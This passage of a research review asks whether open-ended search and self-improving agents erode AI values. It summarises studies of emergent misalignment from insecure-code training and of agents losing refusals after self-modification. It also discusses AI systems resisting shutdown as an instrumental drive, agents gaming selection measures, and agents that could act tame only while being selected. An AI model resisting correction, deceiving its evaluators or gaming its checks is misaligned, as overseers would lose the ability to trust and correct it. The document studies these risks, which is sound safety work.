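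Many people feel that a truly intelligent machine would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. One can call him irrational, but he might be brilliant at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays. Stuart Armstrong has also defended the orthogonality thesis, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite his defence. Anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that there is at least one goal that no designer could give a highly intelligent machine, and it is hard to see why counting sand would be such a goal.

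The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals are likely. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any goal we like would be easy in practice. He also thinks an intelligent alien that had evolved might well care about food, injury and offspring, and that one from a social species might be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. An artificial mind, he says, need not care about any of these things. But an agent bred among competitors by an open-ended search has a history more like the alien's than like that of a machine designed to count sand. One could therefore accept the thesis and still expect such agents to have fairly predictable values.

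Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, better supports the second step. The thesis is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" of this sort, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because these are means to an end and need not feel like urges, just as most adults file a tax return but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

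To see how this supports the second step, imagine a search that tests agents in 1,000 simulated worlds, each of which rewards something different. A good memory adds 5 points in every world. A fondness for collecting wood adds 20 points in the 10 worlds where wood is useful, but wastes time and so loses 1 point in each of the other 990. On average, memory adds 5 points and the fondness for wood adds (10 × 20 − 990 × 1) / 1,000, or about −0.8. Selection would spread good memories through the population and remove the wood collectors, along with agents that have any other taste that helps in only a few worlds.

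This depends on the worlds having little in common. If wood were useful in 600 of them, the same fondness for it would be worth (600 × 20 − 400 × 1) / 1,000, or 11.6 points, and it would spread faster than memory. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect something like this, because resources and survival are useful in nearly every world worth simulating. An agent could seek them purely as a means, working out each time that they would help, but a search might more easily produce agents that just like having them, much as evolution produced animals that like food. If so, the argument that selection favours general skills also implies that it favours an appetite for resources and survival, which is a kind of value, though not a reassuring one. A varied set of tasks might also favour agents that work out what earns points in the current world and pursue that, whatever it is.

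Selection doesn't always favour skill either. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Thinking uses resources, so an agent in an easy world may do better without it. The second step therefore depends on a search that keeps supplying problems hard enough to make skill worthwhile, as POET and related algorithms are designed to do.

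### Whether skill travels further than good values

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes the related claim that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He thinks that very different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. In his view, a system could use that thinking for many different goals, and he sees no comparably strong pull towards the ones its designers prefer.

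His example resembles open-ended training in some ways. A fictional company trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, gives them objectives in ordinary English, and teaches them to let certain characters switch them off and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, and they answer well. Then one system becomes able to master subjects like physics and bioengineering far beyond its training. It keeps the habits that stopped it from fooling itself about the world, because they help with everything, but it is no longer willing to be switched off, because that would get in the way of almost any goal.

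*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate about this claim, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on why an AI's capabilities might improve without its values improving. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that produces good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere. The two equally skilled agents above illustrate the same problem, and researchers have since produced small versions of it in experiments on goal misgeneralization.

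The review also covers the opposite view, from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that alignment generalises further than capability. People generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that could learn preferences from people at all could learn preferences about things nobody can do yet, and it could ask when unsure.

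Byrnes thinks that much of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise the AI. He describes three ingredients that let humans go from stone tools to modern science: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Open-ended search tries to achieve roughly the same three things. A system with all three keeps creating new options for itself, so it keeps facing situations that nobody trained it for. Millidge's view looks plausible if people check every new discovery and give feedback on it. But if the system runs through many rounds on its own, its motives have to survive changes that nobody tested, and Soares's worry looks much stronger.

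Soares mostly summarises his position instead of arguing for it. He expects AI systems to do better and better on tests of alignment before the leap, which he admits is an inconvenient feature of his model. Good results therefore wouldn't count against his claim. He may be right, but this makes the claim very hard to test in advance. It also differs somewhat from the second step, because it is about whether good values would last once an AI had become much more capable, not which values selection produces.

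### Selection for vices and for cooperation

Clune warns that a simulated world "red in tooth and claw" could breed human vices, which contradicts the idea that the resulting values are arbitrary. He adds that a researcher might build such a world by accident. People who train AI are routinely surprised by how it earns reward, and they could create incentives for deception without noticing. He also worries that some conditions that make an AI-generating algorithm more likely to succeed could also make the values of the AI it produces more dangerous. If fierce competition led to general AI faster, or if people believed it would, some organisations might choose it despite the risk.

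*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, gives a general reason to expect vices. It describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive and notes that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions, so intelligent aliens might share human failings such as selfishness and a hunger for power.

A standard puzzle from game theory shows some of those conditions. Agents meet in pairs, and in each round each agent chooses to help or cheat. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other helps, the cheater gets 5 and the helper gets nothing. Suppose half the agents always cheat, and the other half are reciprocators, who help in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Their average scores per partner are as follows.

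| | One round with each partner | Ten rounds with each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Cheats | 3 | 12 |

With a single round, cheats score twice as much and will take over. With ten rounds, the reciprocators take over, because a pair of them gets 30 points each by helping every time, while a cheat gets 5 points once and then 1 point a round. The criterion is the same in both columns and doesn't include fairness, so the kind of agent the search produces depends on how long the relationship lasts.

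This isn't yet a good value in the full sense. A reciprocator helps because it benefits from helping, and it might stop if it became clever enough to see when a partner could no longer retaliate. Bostrom has a similar worry about a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi and that cooperates with people only as long as that gets it more digits. But he also describes how cooperation could become more than a means to other goals. If agents can inspect each other's goals, an agent that really wants to keep its promises will find partners who would refuse to deal with one that merely says it does. Agents would then benefit from having promise-keeping as a final goal. Designers of simulated worlds could try to create these conditions, though someone would have to show that the trait survives outside the simulation.

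Nobody can predict whether selection will favour good values, bad ones or neither without knowing what the environments reward. Open-endedness therefore can't be relied on to produce good values by itself, because somebody has to choose the conditions that lead to them. But this also means the choice of environments matters a great deal, which would not be true if the resulting values were arbitrary.

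### Narrow training with broad effects

There is experimental evidence against the idea that training leaves existing values untouched. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took language models that already behaved well, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on a narrow task. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. None of the examples contained an opinion about people, politics or AI.

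The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

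Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. The original training apparently changed the model's general conduct because the examples showed the assistant secretly putting security holes into a stranger's program, which implied that it meant harm.

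The experiment is limited as evidence about open-ended search because it used ordinary directed training on data that the researchers had chosen for being harmful. The retrained models also still answered most questions normally, and the experiment measured what they said, which is an imperfect guide to what a system would pursue. Still, it refutes the assumption that narrow practice on a technical skill can't affect anything else. An open-ended search that starts from a language model might train it on thousands of generated tasks, and if some of these reward sneaky solutions, its behavior on other tasks may change too. An Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat on programming tasks supports this, and other researchers have measured drift in agents that modify themselves.

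The effect could presumably also work in the other direction, with practice on tasks that reward care and candour improving a model's conduct generally. The insecure-code experiment doesn't show this, but it makes it less safe to assume that capability training is neutral with respect to values.

### What evolution did to human values

Evolution makes it hard to generalise about selection and values. It selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced a species that argues about justice. Two groups of writers draw nearly opposite lessons from this.

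Ecoffet and colleagues think that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity having transcended the evolutionary incentive that produced it. Reason presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, but people then used it to work out where their desires came from, to question them, and to build institutions that serve other ends. If we organised society purely to maximise reproduction, love, virtue, creativity and justice would largely disappear as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may even be desirable for the agents of an open-ended search to transcend their incentives too, which conflicts with the usual aim in AI safety of tying an AI's incentives closely to an objective that people have chosen.

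Soares sees the same history as a failure of alignment. Evolution selected apes for the number of their descendants and produced humans who eat for pleasure and invented condoms. We can now understand genetic fitness and pursue it deliberately, but we don't want to. Byrnes remarks that if we did, people would bid their life savings to be sperm donors.

The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about what to count as evolution's ideal objective. If it was beneficial intelligence, as in the table above, humans came closer to it by abandoning the explicit incentive, but if it was reproduction, they fell short of it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, points out that evolution has no goals, so no fact about evolution can settle which of these is right.

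An AI's designers do have goals, though, which makes the optimistic lesson harder to apply. An AI that transcended its incentives would be in the position humans are in now, and its designers would be in evolution's position. The AI might see its departure from those incentives as the source of everything worthwhile about it, but whether people would agree depends entirely on what it had come to care about. We approve of what humans ended up valuing, but we are the product of the process we are judging, and a species that had come to prize cruelty might be just as pleased with itself. So human history is fairly weak evidence that transcendence tends to turn out well for anyone else. Ecoffet and colleagues also accept that designers could probably build an AI that never transcends its objective, so we can't count on transcendence happening either.

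Moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, would make this more hopeful. Ecoffet and colleagues note that philosophers still debate it, but that if it is true, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reason their way to our moral judgements. Human morality would then be partly a discovery that other intelligent beings could also make. Bostrom argues that even if anyone who fully understands the moral facts is bound to act on them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. Moral realism would therefore help only if the search also favoured that ability, and a search that rewards results in simulated worlds might or might not do so.

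How badly evolution failed is also debatable, even if reproduction is the standard. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, argues that evolution did extremely well by that standard, since human intelligence enormously increased the number of humans. If intelligent species often became too clever to reproduce, he would expect to find traces of earlier ones, such as ruined cities, and there are none. But the absence of ruins may only show that such intelligence is rare, and birth rates in most countries have now fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, and that whether this counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

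None of these writers thinks that human values are arbitrary. People love their children, enjoy sugar and resent cheats, and each of these plausibly helped their ancestors. But nobody could have predicted the later history of human morality from the rule that survivors reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues say biology and psychology have yet to settle how human morality evolved, how inevitable it was, and which pressures would make a similar result more or less likely. We know of only one species that has developed moral philosophy, so these questions may stay open for a long time.

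### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Some researchers doubt that evolution is much of a guide to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that each generation of animals goes through many billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die. Only a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits remains. As Byrnes summarises the argument, once humans became able to pass on ideas in bulk, which no other animal can do, their abilities rose sharply. AI systems already learn from a huge stock of human ideas, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump from them.

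*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence for everything else. That seems right, because Pope's point is mainly about how suddenly capability might rise and doesn't settle whether a search will produce agents with unintended desires.

Byrnes makes a different complaint in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it until it plays well. For humans, the inner algorithm is the brain and the outer one is evolution. He thinks programmers will write a general AI's learning algorithm themselves, so training the AI will correspond to a person's learning over a lifetime. Evolution would at most correspond to an automatic search for a few settings.

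In his later review, Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. She tests the design in Africa, where it works. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and people who take drugs to change the drives she gave them. Ev chose every drive on purpose but still couldn't predict what people would want once they could remake their surroundings. Byrnes expects AI developers to get similar surprises, although they will have tools that Ev lacked, such as ways to look inside the AI and supervise it while it runs.

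His complaint about the analogy is weaker against open-endedness research than against most AI development, because it assumes that people write the learning algorithm. Clune's AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) would automate that step, so an AI-GA would work much more like evolution. But Pope's disanalogy still applies to a system like POET, which copies a trained walker along with everything it has learned. So for an AI-GA, evolution is poor evidence that capability will jump suddenly, but somewhat better evidence that agents will develop goals their designers didn't ask for.

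## What open-ended systems have produced so far

Evolution is a single case, and people disagree about how to interpret it. Researchers have also been building open-ended systems for some years. The second step of the claim roughly predicts that these systems should have become more skilled without acquiring any particular values. Their gains in skill are well documented, but there is much less evidence about values, because the people who built them mostly measured only skill.

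### Agents in generated worlds

POET selected for walkers that could cross its obstacle courses, and they crossed some that walkers trained from scratch could not. Wang and colleagues didn't measure alignment, but it is hard to say what they could have measured, because a walker can't lie, refuse an instruction or hurt anyone.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied a similar idea to three-dimensional games, in which simulated players pursue goals such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. Training kept adjusting the games to what the players could currently learn from. The last generation of players had trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, and made progress on nearly every new game DeepMind tested them on, including hide and seek.

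Each player in XLand received its goal as part of its input, which comes close to what the second step describes. A player would hide or seek depending on the goal it was given, and the training favoured neither aim. The training did favour pursuing whatever goal the input specified. Some developers would be happy with that disposition, at least if the right people wrote the goals.

AdA, which followed in 2023, learned to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error within minutes, about as fast as human players. But even AdA's novelty eventually levels off, and nobody has yet run a system that kept producing new things long enough to reveal how unlimited selection would change an agent's values.

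### Programs that rewrite programs

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts it among the empirical systems for self-improvement. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. A matrix multiplication algorithm has no values, so AlphaEvolve adds to the evidence about capability but not to the evidence about values.

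The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Clune, one of its senior authors, had in mind for his AI-generating algorithms. Its artifacts are coding agents, each made up of a language model and the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. The language model was kept frozen, so only the program around it could evolve.

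A run starts with one deliberately simple agent in an archive. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, though any agent can be picked. The parent analyses the logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark, proposes a feature that might help, and writes it into its code to create a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on the same benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

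After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains carried over to models that the search had never used. When run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

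Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which always built on its latest working agent. It did worse on both benchmarks because one poor modification made later improvements harder. In the full version, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. These results show the kind of dead end in direct improvement that Lehman and Stanley described, and they are decent evidence that open-ended exploration adds capability.

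Several groups have since extended the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores badly may still have descendants that score well. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can edit the improvement procedure itself, changing how the search produces later agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also concerns coding agents that modify their own source code, and it acknowledges that the project included no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

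| System | What it selected for | Main result | Measure of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET (2019) | Progress along a course, and new courses of suitable difficulty | Solved courses on which direct training scored under 40 of the 230 points needed | None |
| XLand (2021) | Achieving the goal of each game | Progress on nearly every new game | None |
| AdA (2023) | Reward on unfamiliar tasks | Adapted about as fast as people; novelty levelled off after about a month | None |
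| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Score from an automatic evaluator | Multiplied 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 steps instead of 49 | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Coding score, with a preference for agents with few children | SWE-bench from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, Polyglot from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent | No score; monitoring found no harmful behaviour |

The right-hand column mostly reflects what researchers chose to measure, and capability scores alone don't show whether the agents' values changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have become more or less honest over 80 rounds with the same coding scores. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes to their code and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. This is reassuring, but it is a much weaker check than testing the agents' values before and after. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety,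 self-improvement could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. The capability scores may also be unreliable, since self-modifying agents sometimes game the measure that selects them.

### Self-improvement and the loss of caution

Agents built on language models are better test subjects than walkers. Developers have trained most of the underlying models to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can count refusals before and after an agent improves itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) for agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow.

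Of the systems Shao and colleagues tested, Absolute-Zero is perhaps the most like an open-ended search. A single model invents programming tasks and solves them, and it is rewarded more for inventing tasks it can learn from. They compared four versions with the models they were trained from, on up to four safety benchmarks, and safety fell in all 14 comparisons. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. On the fourth, RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious programs, the trained models almost never refused.

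| What changed | System | Requests refused before | Requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Absolute-Zero, smaller coding model | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| The model | Absolute-Zero, larger coding model | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| The memory | SE-Agent | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The workflow | AFlow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SE-Agent writes itself notes on strategy after working on software problems. Three rounds of notes about fixing software cut its refusals by almost half, even though its underlying model did not change. AFlow rearranges the steps in which a language model drafts, reviews and combines answers. After 20 rounds of tuning for coding accuracy, it settled on drafting three answers separately and then selecting among them. The selection step could favour more detailed answers, which may be more harmful when somebody has asked for malware.

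Another of their experiments suggests that such changes can be sudden. A simulated customer service agent, which remembered how customers had rated it, behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The experiment covered one simulated agent, and each test had only 10 questions, but it is easy to see how a sensible reward led to a bad habit.

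Shao and colleagues also tried some simple remedies, but none restored the original level of safety. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references and to decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the 64.0 per cent it started with.

The experiment with SE-Agent's notes leaves open whether the content of the notes mattered or whether any long addition to the prompt would have distracted the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had agents built on seven language models gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing chores in a simulated house. The agents stored short notes on what had worked and retrieved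 the most relevant ones for each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

The agents carried out a larger share of harmful tasks for all seven models on all three benchmarks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, the share rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the control, Zhao and colleagues used agents that gather notes continuously. GPT-4o carried out 51 per cent of the harmful tasks with its notes, but only 38 per cent when the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. The other models followed roughly the same pattern, so the content of the notes seems to be responsible.

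Zhao and colleagues' explanation for this is that such notes describe how to get things done, and an agent that has only met harmless tasks has no notes about when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe. Mixing in memories of refusing harmful tasks kept the rate of harmful behaviour down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### When bad habits spread and when they die out

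Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, study a similar drift, but they use "alignment" for almost any behaviour that training has instilled. In their first experiment, it is using a coding tool to solve hard mathematics problems. They trained a small model to use the tool, gave it easy problems it could solve without the tool, and kept a history of its rewards in its prompt. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The untrained version's tool use also fell, but it lost only 4.5 points of accuracy.

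This shows that experience can weaken trained habits, but a preference for a coding tool is hardly a moral value. The result also fits poorly with the second step, since the model lost skill along with the habit. Practice on easy problems favored behavior that saved effort.

The second experiment is more relevant to values. In each round, eight agents decide whether to join a scheme. In one version, each member's capital grows by 20 per cent if at least four agents join and shrinks by 20 per cent if fewer do. Agents that stay out keep what they have. Han and colleagues had trained some of the models to stay out, and in this version one training method cut the initial rate of joining from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent.

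The outcome depended on the threshold. When two or four members were enough, early successes encouraged other agents to join, and in one run all eight had joined by the third round. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged them, and joining often fell close to zero. As with the reciprocators and cheats in the earlier example, which behaviour spread depended on the conditions. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, however, joining meant sharing information, and agents that stayed out lost nothing by it, so one could equally describe the result as agents learning to cooperate.

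Their third experiment gives some grounds for optimism. Groups of agents bargained over a number, with each agent assigned to push it up or down. Untrained agents abandoned their roles more and more often over six rounds, while agents trained to keep their roles mostly did. So training can withstand this sort of pressure at least some of the time.

### A personal assistant and its unchanging twin

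*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, pairs each self-improving agent with an otherwise identical agent that can't change. The researchers built a simulated office for a personal assistant, with the emails, calendar, health records and finances of a fictional person. The assistant first does ordinary tasks and gets feedback on them. Depending on the experiment, it can rewrite its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then freeze it and give it tasks that it can complete either safely or unsafely.

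The failures are ordinary. One assistant wrote a tool for handling private records that made removing sensitive details optional, when it should have been the default. Other failures came from rules with words like "always", which made sense for the task that prompted them but later overrode a safety instruction.

In the headline result, the self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their unchanging twins failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the twin would pass and the self-improving agent would fail. They note that the cases they found may not be representative. A fairer comparison uses all the candidate tests they tried during the search, on which the self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 per cent) and their twins failed 833 (24.3 per cent). Even these figures probably overstate failure slightly,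 because the search kept revising the tests to expose it.

Of those candidate tests, 514 made only the self-improving agent fail and 242 made only its twin fail. The 242 could include cases in which self-improvement made the agent safer, as well as cases of luck. The self-improving agents still failed more of these tests overall. They were also more capable, completing 47.2 per cent of the 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for their twins.

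### Whether the agents' values changed

These studies fit the first meaning of "indifferent to values" much better than the other two. Their selection criteria, such as solving software problems or pleasing a customer, don't include safety. But safety neither stayed the same nor changed at random. In the tests of harmful requests, self-improvement made nearly every agent more compliant. If selection were neutral between values, we would expect about as many agents to become more cautious as less cautious.

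It is less clear that anything that could be called values changed. In most of these experiments the language model stayed the same, and deleting the notes or tools would presumably have restored the original behaviour. Similarly, a nurse who follows a bad manual may harm a patient by giving the wrong dose without having become a worse person. The Absolute-Zero results are harder to explain this way because the training changed the model itself.

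Greater ability can also look like worse values. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, tries to carry out the other 40, and succeeds with 10. After improving itself, it still refuses 60 but succeeds with 30 of the 40 it tries. The rate of harm has tripled, although the agent's willingness to do harm has not changed.

When Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had gone from safe to unsafe, they found that some of the change came from greater ability. In the simulated house, between 18 and 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the agent had learned from its notes to format its output properly. It had been safe earlier because its commands didn't work. Two of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, so some of their safe answers may have been safe only because they were useless.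 Greater ability doesn't explain everything, though. Refusing takes very little skill, yet SE-Agent went from refusing almost every request for malware to refusing about half of them.

Refusal is also a narrow measure. An agent could refuse every request for malware and still deceive its user, and none of these studies tested whether agents became crueller or more inclined to seek power. They mainly support the conclusion that agents tend to become less cautious when people select them only for completing tasks. That is worse in practice than selection having no effect on caution, but much less than agents acquiring a new and alien set of goals.

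### The missing comparison

The drift may also have little to do with open-endedness, since few of these systems would meet the formal definition. SE-Agent and AFlow worked through fixed collections of problems. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, the memory stopped growing before the safety tests began. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement depends on a single objective, unlike a truly open-ended process, and that its exploration rules are fixed.

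Directed training can also make a model less safe. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary, harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and the insecure-code experiment suggests a similar effect. So a drop in refusals after self-improvement could just as easily come from training on tasks that never reward refusal as from open-ended search.

Separating these explanations would require comparing open-ended search with directed training at equal capability, and none of the studies described here does so. The closest evidence is in an appendix by Shao and colleagues, where 63.5 per cent of answers were safe with reinforcement learning through self-play and 52.25 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. If anything, this favours the more open-ended method, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so it would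 be rash to conclude much from two numbers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine would suit the proper experiment because it already has a version without open-ended exploration. Researchers would start both versions from the same agent and language model, and save an agent from each run when it first solved, say, 35 per cent of a separate set of coding problems. They would then give the saved agents safety tests that had played no part in selection. The tests would have to record refusals, attempts and successes separately to distinguish an agent's willingness from its ability. A third group of agents, improved by hand to the same 35 per cent, would show how much of the drift comes from self-improvement of any kind.

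Some recent papers have useful methods for measuring how safety changes as agents modify themselves. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* holds fixed the component that edits the agent, which isolates changes in how the edited agent handles authorization. *SAHOO* (2026) measures drift from the original model instead of from the previous version, because many small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step looks alarming. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several new benchmarks, including one that checks whether problems in a skill an agent wrote for itself carry over into a new session.

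If agents from both versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine refused equally often, the likely cause would be selection on coding scores, and the objection would apply just as much to directed training. If agents from the open-ended version had drifted further, or in less predictable directions, that would be the first direct evidence that open-endedness itself makes values worse. Each version would need a fair number of runs, because one odd early mutation could affect all its descendants. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks in 2025, so the experiment would be expensive for a university group but probably not for a large AI company.

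## Whether an open-ended search can be steered

The third step of the claim is that the results of open-ended search are harder to steer than those of directed training. The studies of self-improving agents are only modest evidence on this, because they mostly recorded outcomes and seldom tried to steer them. The case for this step comes mainly from safety papers, several by people who build open-ended systems.

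Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the problem to indirectness, by which they mean that the designer sets incentives for a system of innovation instead of specifying a product. They compare the designer to an organisation that allocates research funds. A funder can pay for battery research but can't guarantee a better battery, and the research may well produce something else.

How directly a designer can control the search depends on the system. In POET, people still write the reward used within each course, so a designer could make the walkers step more lightly by deducting points for heavy steps, just as in directed training. She would have much less control over which courses appear and which walkers end up on them. She would have even less control in one of Clune's AI-generating algorithms, where the search also designs the learning algorithm.

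More control may also mean fewer discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The closely managed scientists would probably make slow progress, while the free ones might publish a better way to make biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues call this a tension between creativity and control, and they don't claim to know how to resolve it.

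### Foxes, toads and replayed runs

Biological evolution gives mixed evidence on whether an open-ended search can be steered. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to deliberate shaping afterwards. But interventions in whole ecologies often go wrong. Cane toads released in Australia badly damaged the local ecology and did not solve the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees".

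The fox breeders kept their animals in captivity and selected them for the trait they wanted, generation after generation, but they started with an animal that evolution had already produced. Nobody selected the toads for anything after their release or could take them back. The foxes are therefore encouraging for a developer who takes an agent from an open-ended search and then trains it to behave well, but they are weak evidence that anyone can steer the search itself. A fox also can't work out what its breeder is looking for, but a clever enough agent could, and it might then act tame only during selection.

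A search is harder to steer if its results depend heavily on chance. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not arise again if the history of life were replayed, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that the evidence on this kind of question is still inconclusive. They propose testing computer searches directly by running a search for a while, saving its state, and continuing it many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The more the continuations differed, the more the outcome would depend on chance events after the save.

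Researchers have since run experiments very close to this one, though not to study safety. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) revisited three evolutionary runs that had found a perfect solution to a problem, after 75, 120 and 172 generations. For each generation up to that point, the researchers restored the whole population and continued it 100 times with new seeds. They recorded which of the more than 36,000 replays found a perfect solution.

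This method can show when a solution became likely. As an invented example, if 10 of 100 replays from generation 40 succeed, and 80 of 100 from generation 41 do, then something changed between those generations that made success much more likely. A safety researcher could count harmful agents instead of solutions to find the last generation at which a harmful result was still unlikely, which would be a good time to intervene.

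An experiment in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) comes closer to steering. It uses Flow-Lenia, a simulated world of lifelike moving patterns. The researchers copy an exact saved state, let some copies run freely, put a temporary wall into others, and measure how far the walled and free copies diverge. Free copies also diverge from each other by chance, so the researchers subtract that divergence to isolate the wall's effect.

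Testing whether a new incentive steers a search requires the same subtraction. A large remainder would only show that the incentive changed the outcome. The designer would still have to check that the change was in the intended direction, because an intervention can have a large effect that nobody intended, as the introduction of cane toads did.

Language models make these experiments a little harder. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model, Gemini, helps to write and mutate the reward functions that agents learn from. The researchers fixed the random seeds for the rest of the system but not for Gemini, so they can't guarantee that anyone could repeat a run exactly. They could still fork a run, since the continuations are supposed to differ. But the researchers in the replay study first ran their searches without detailed records, then reproduced the three interesting ones exactly to record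 every generation. With a system like *Habitats*, they would have had to save everything the first time.

### Filling some niches and not others

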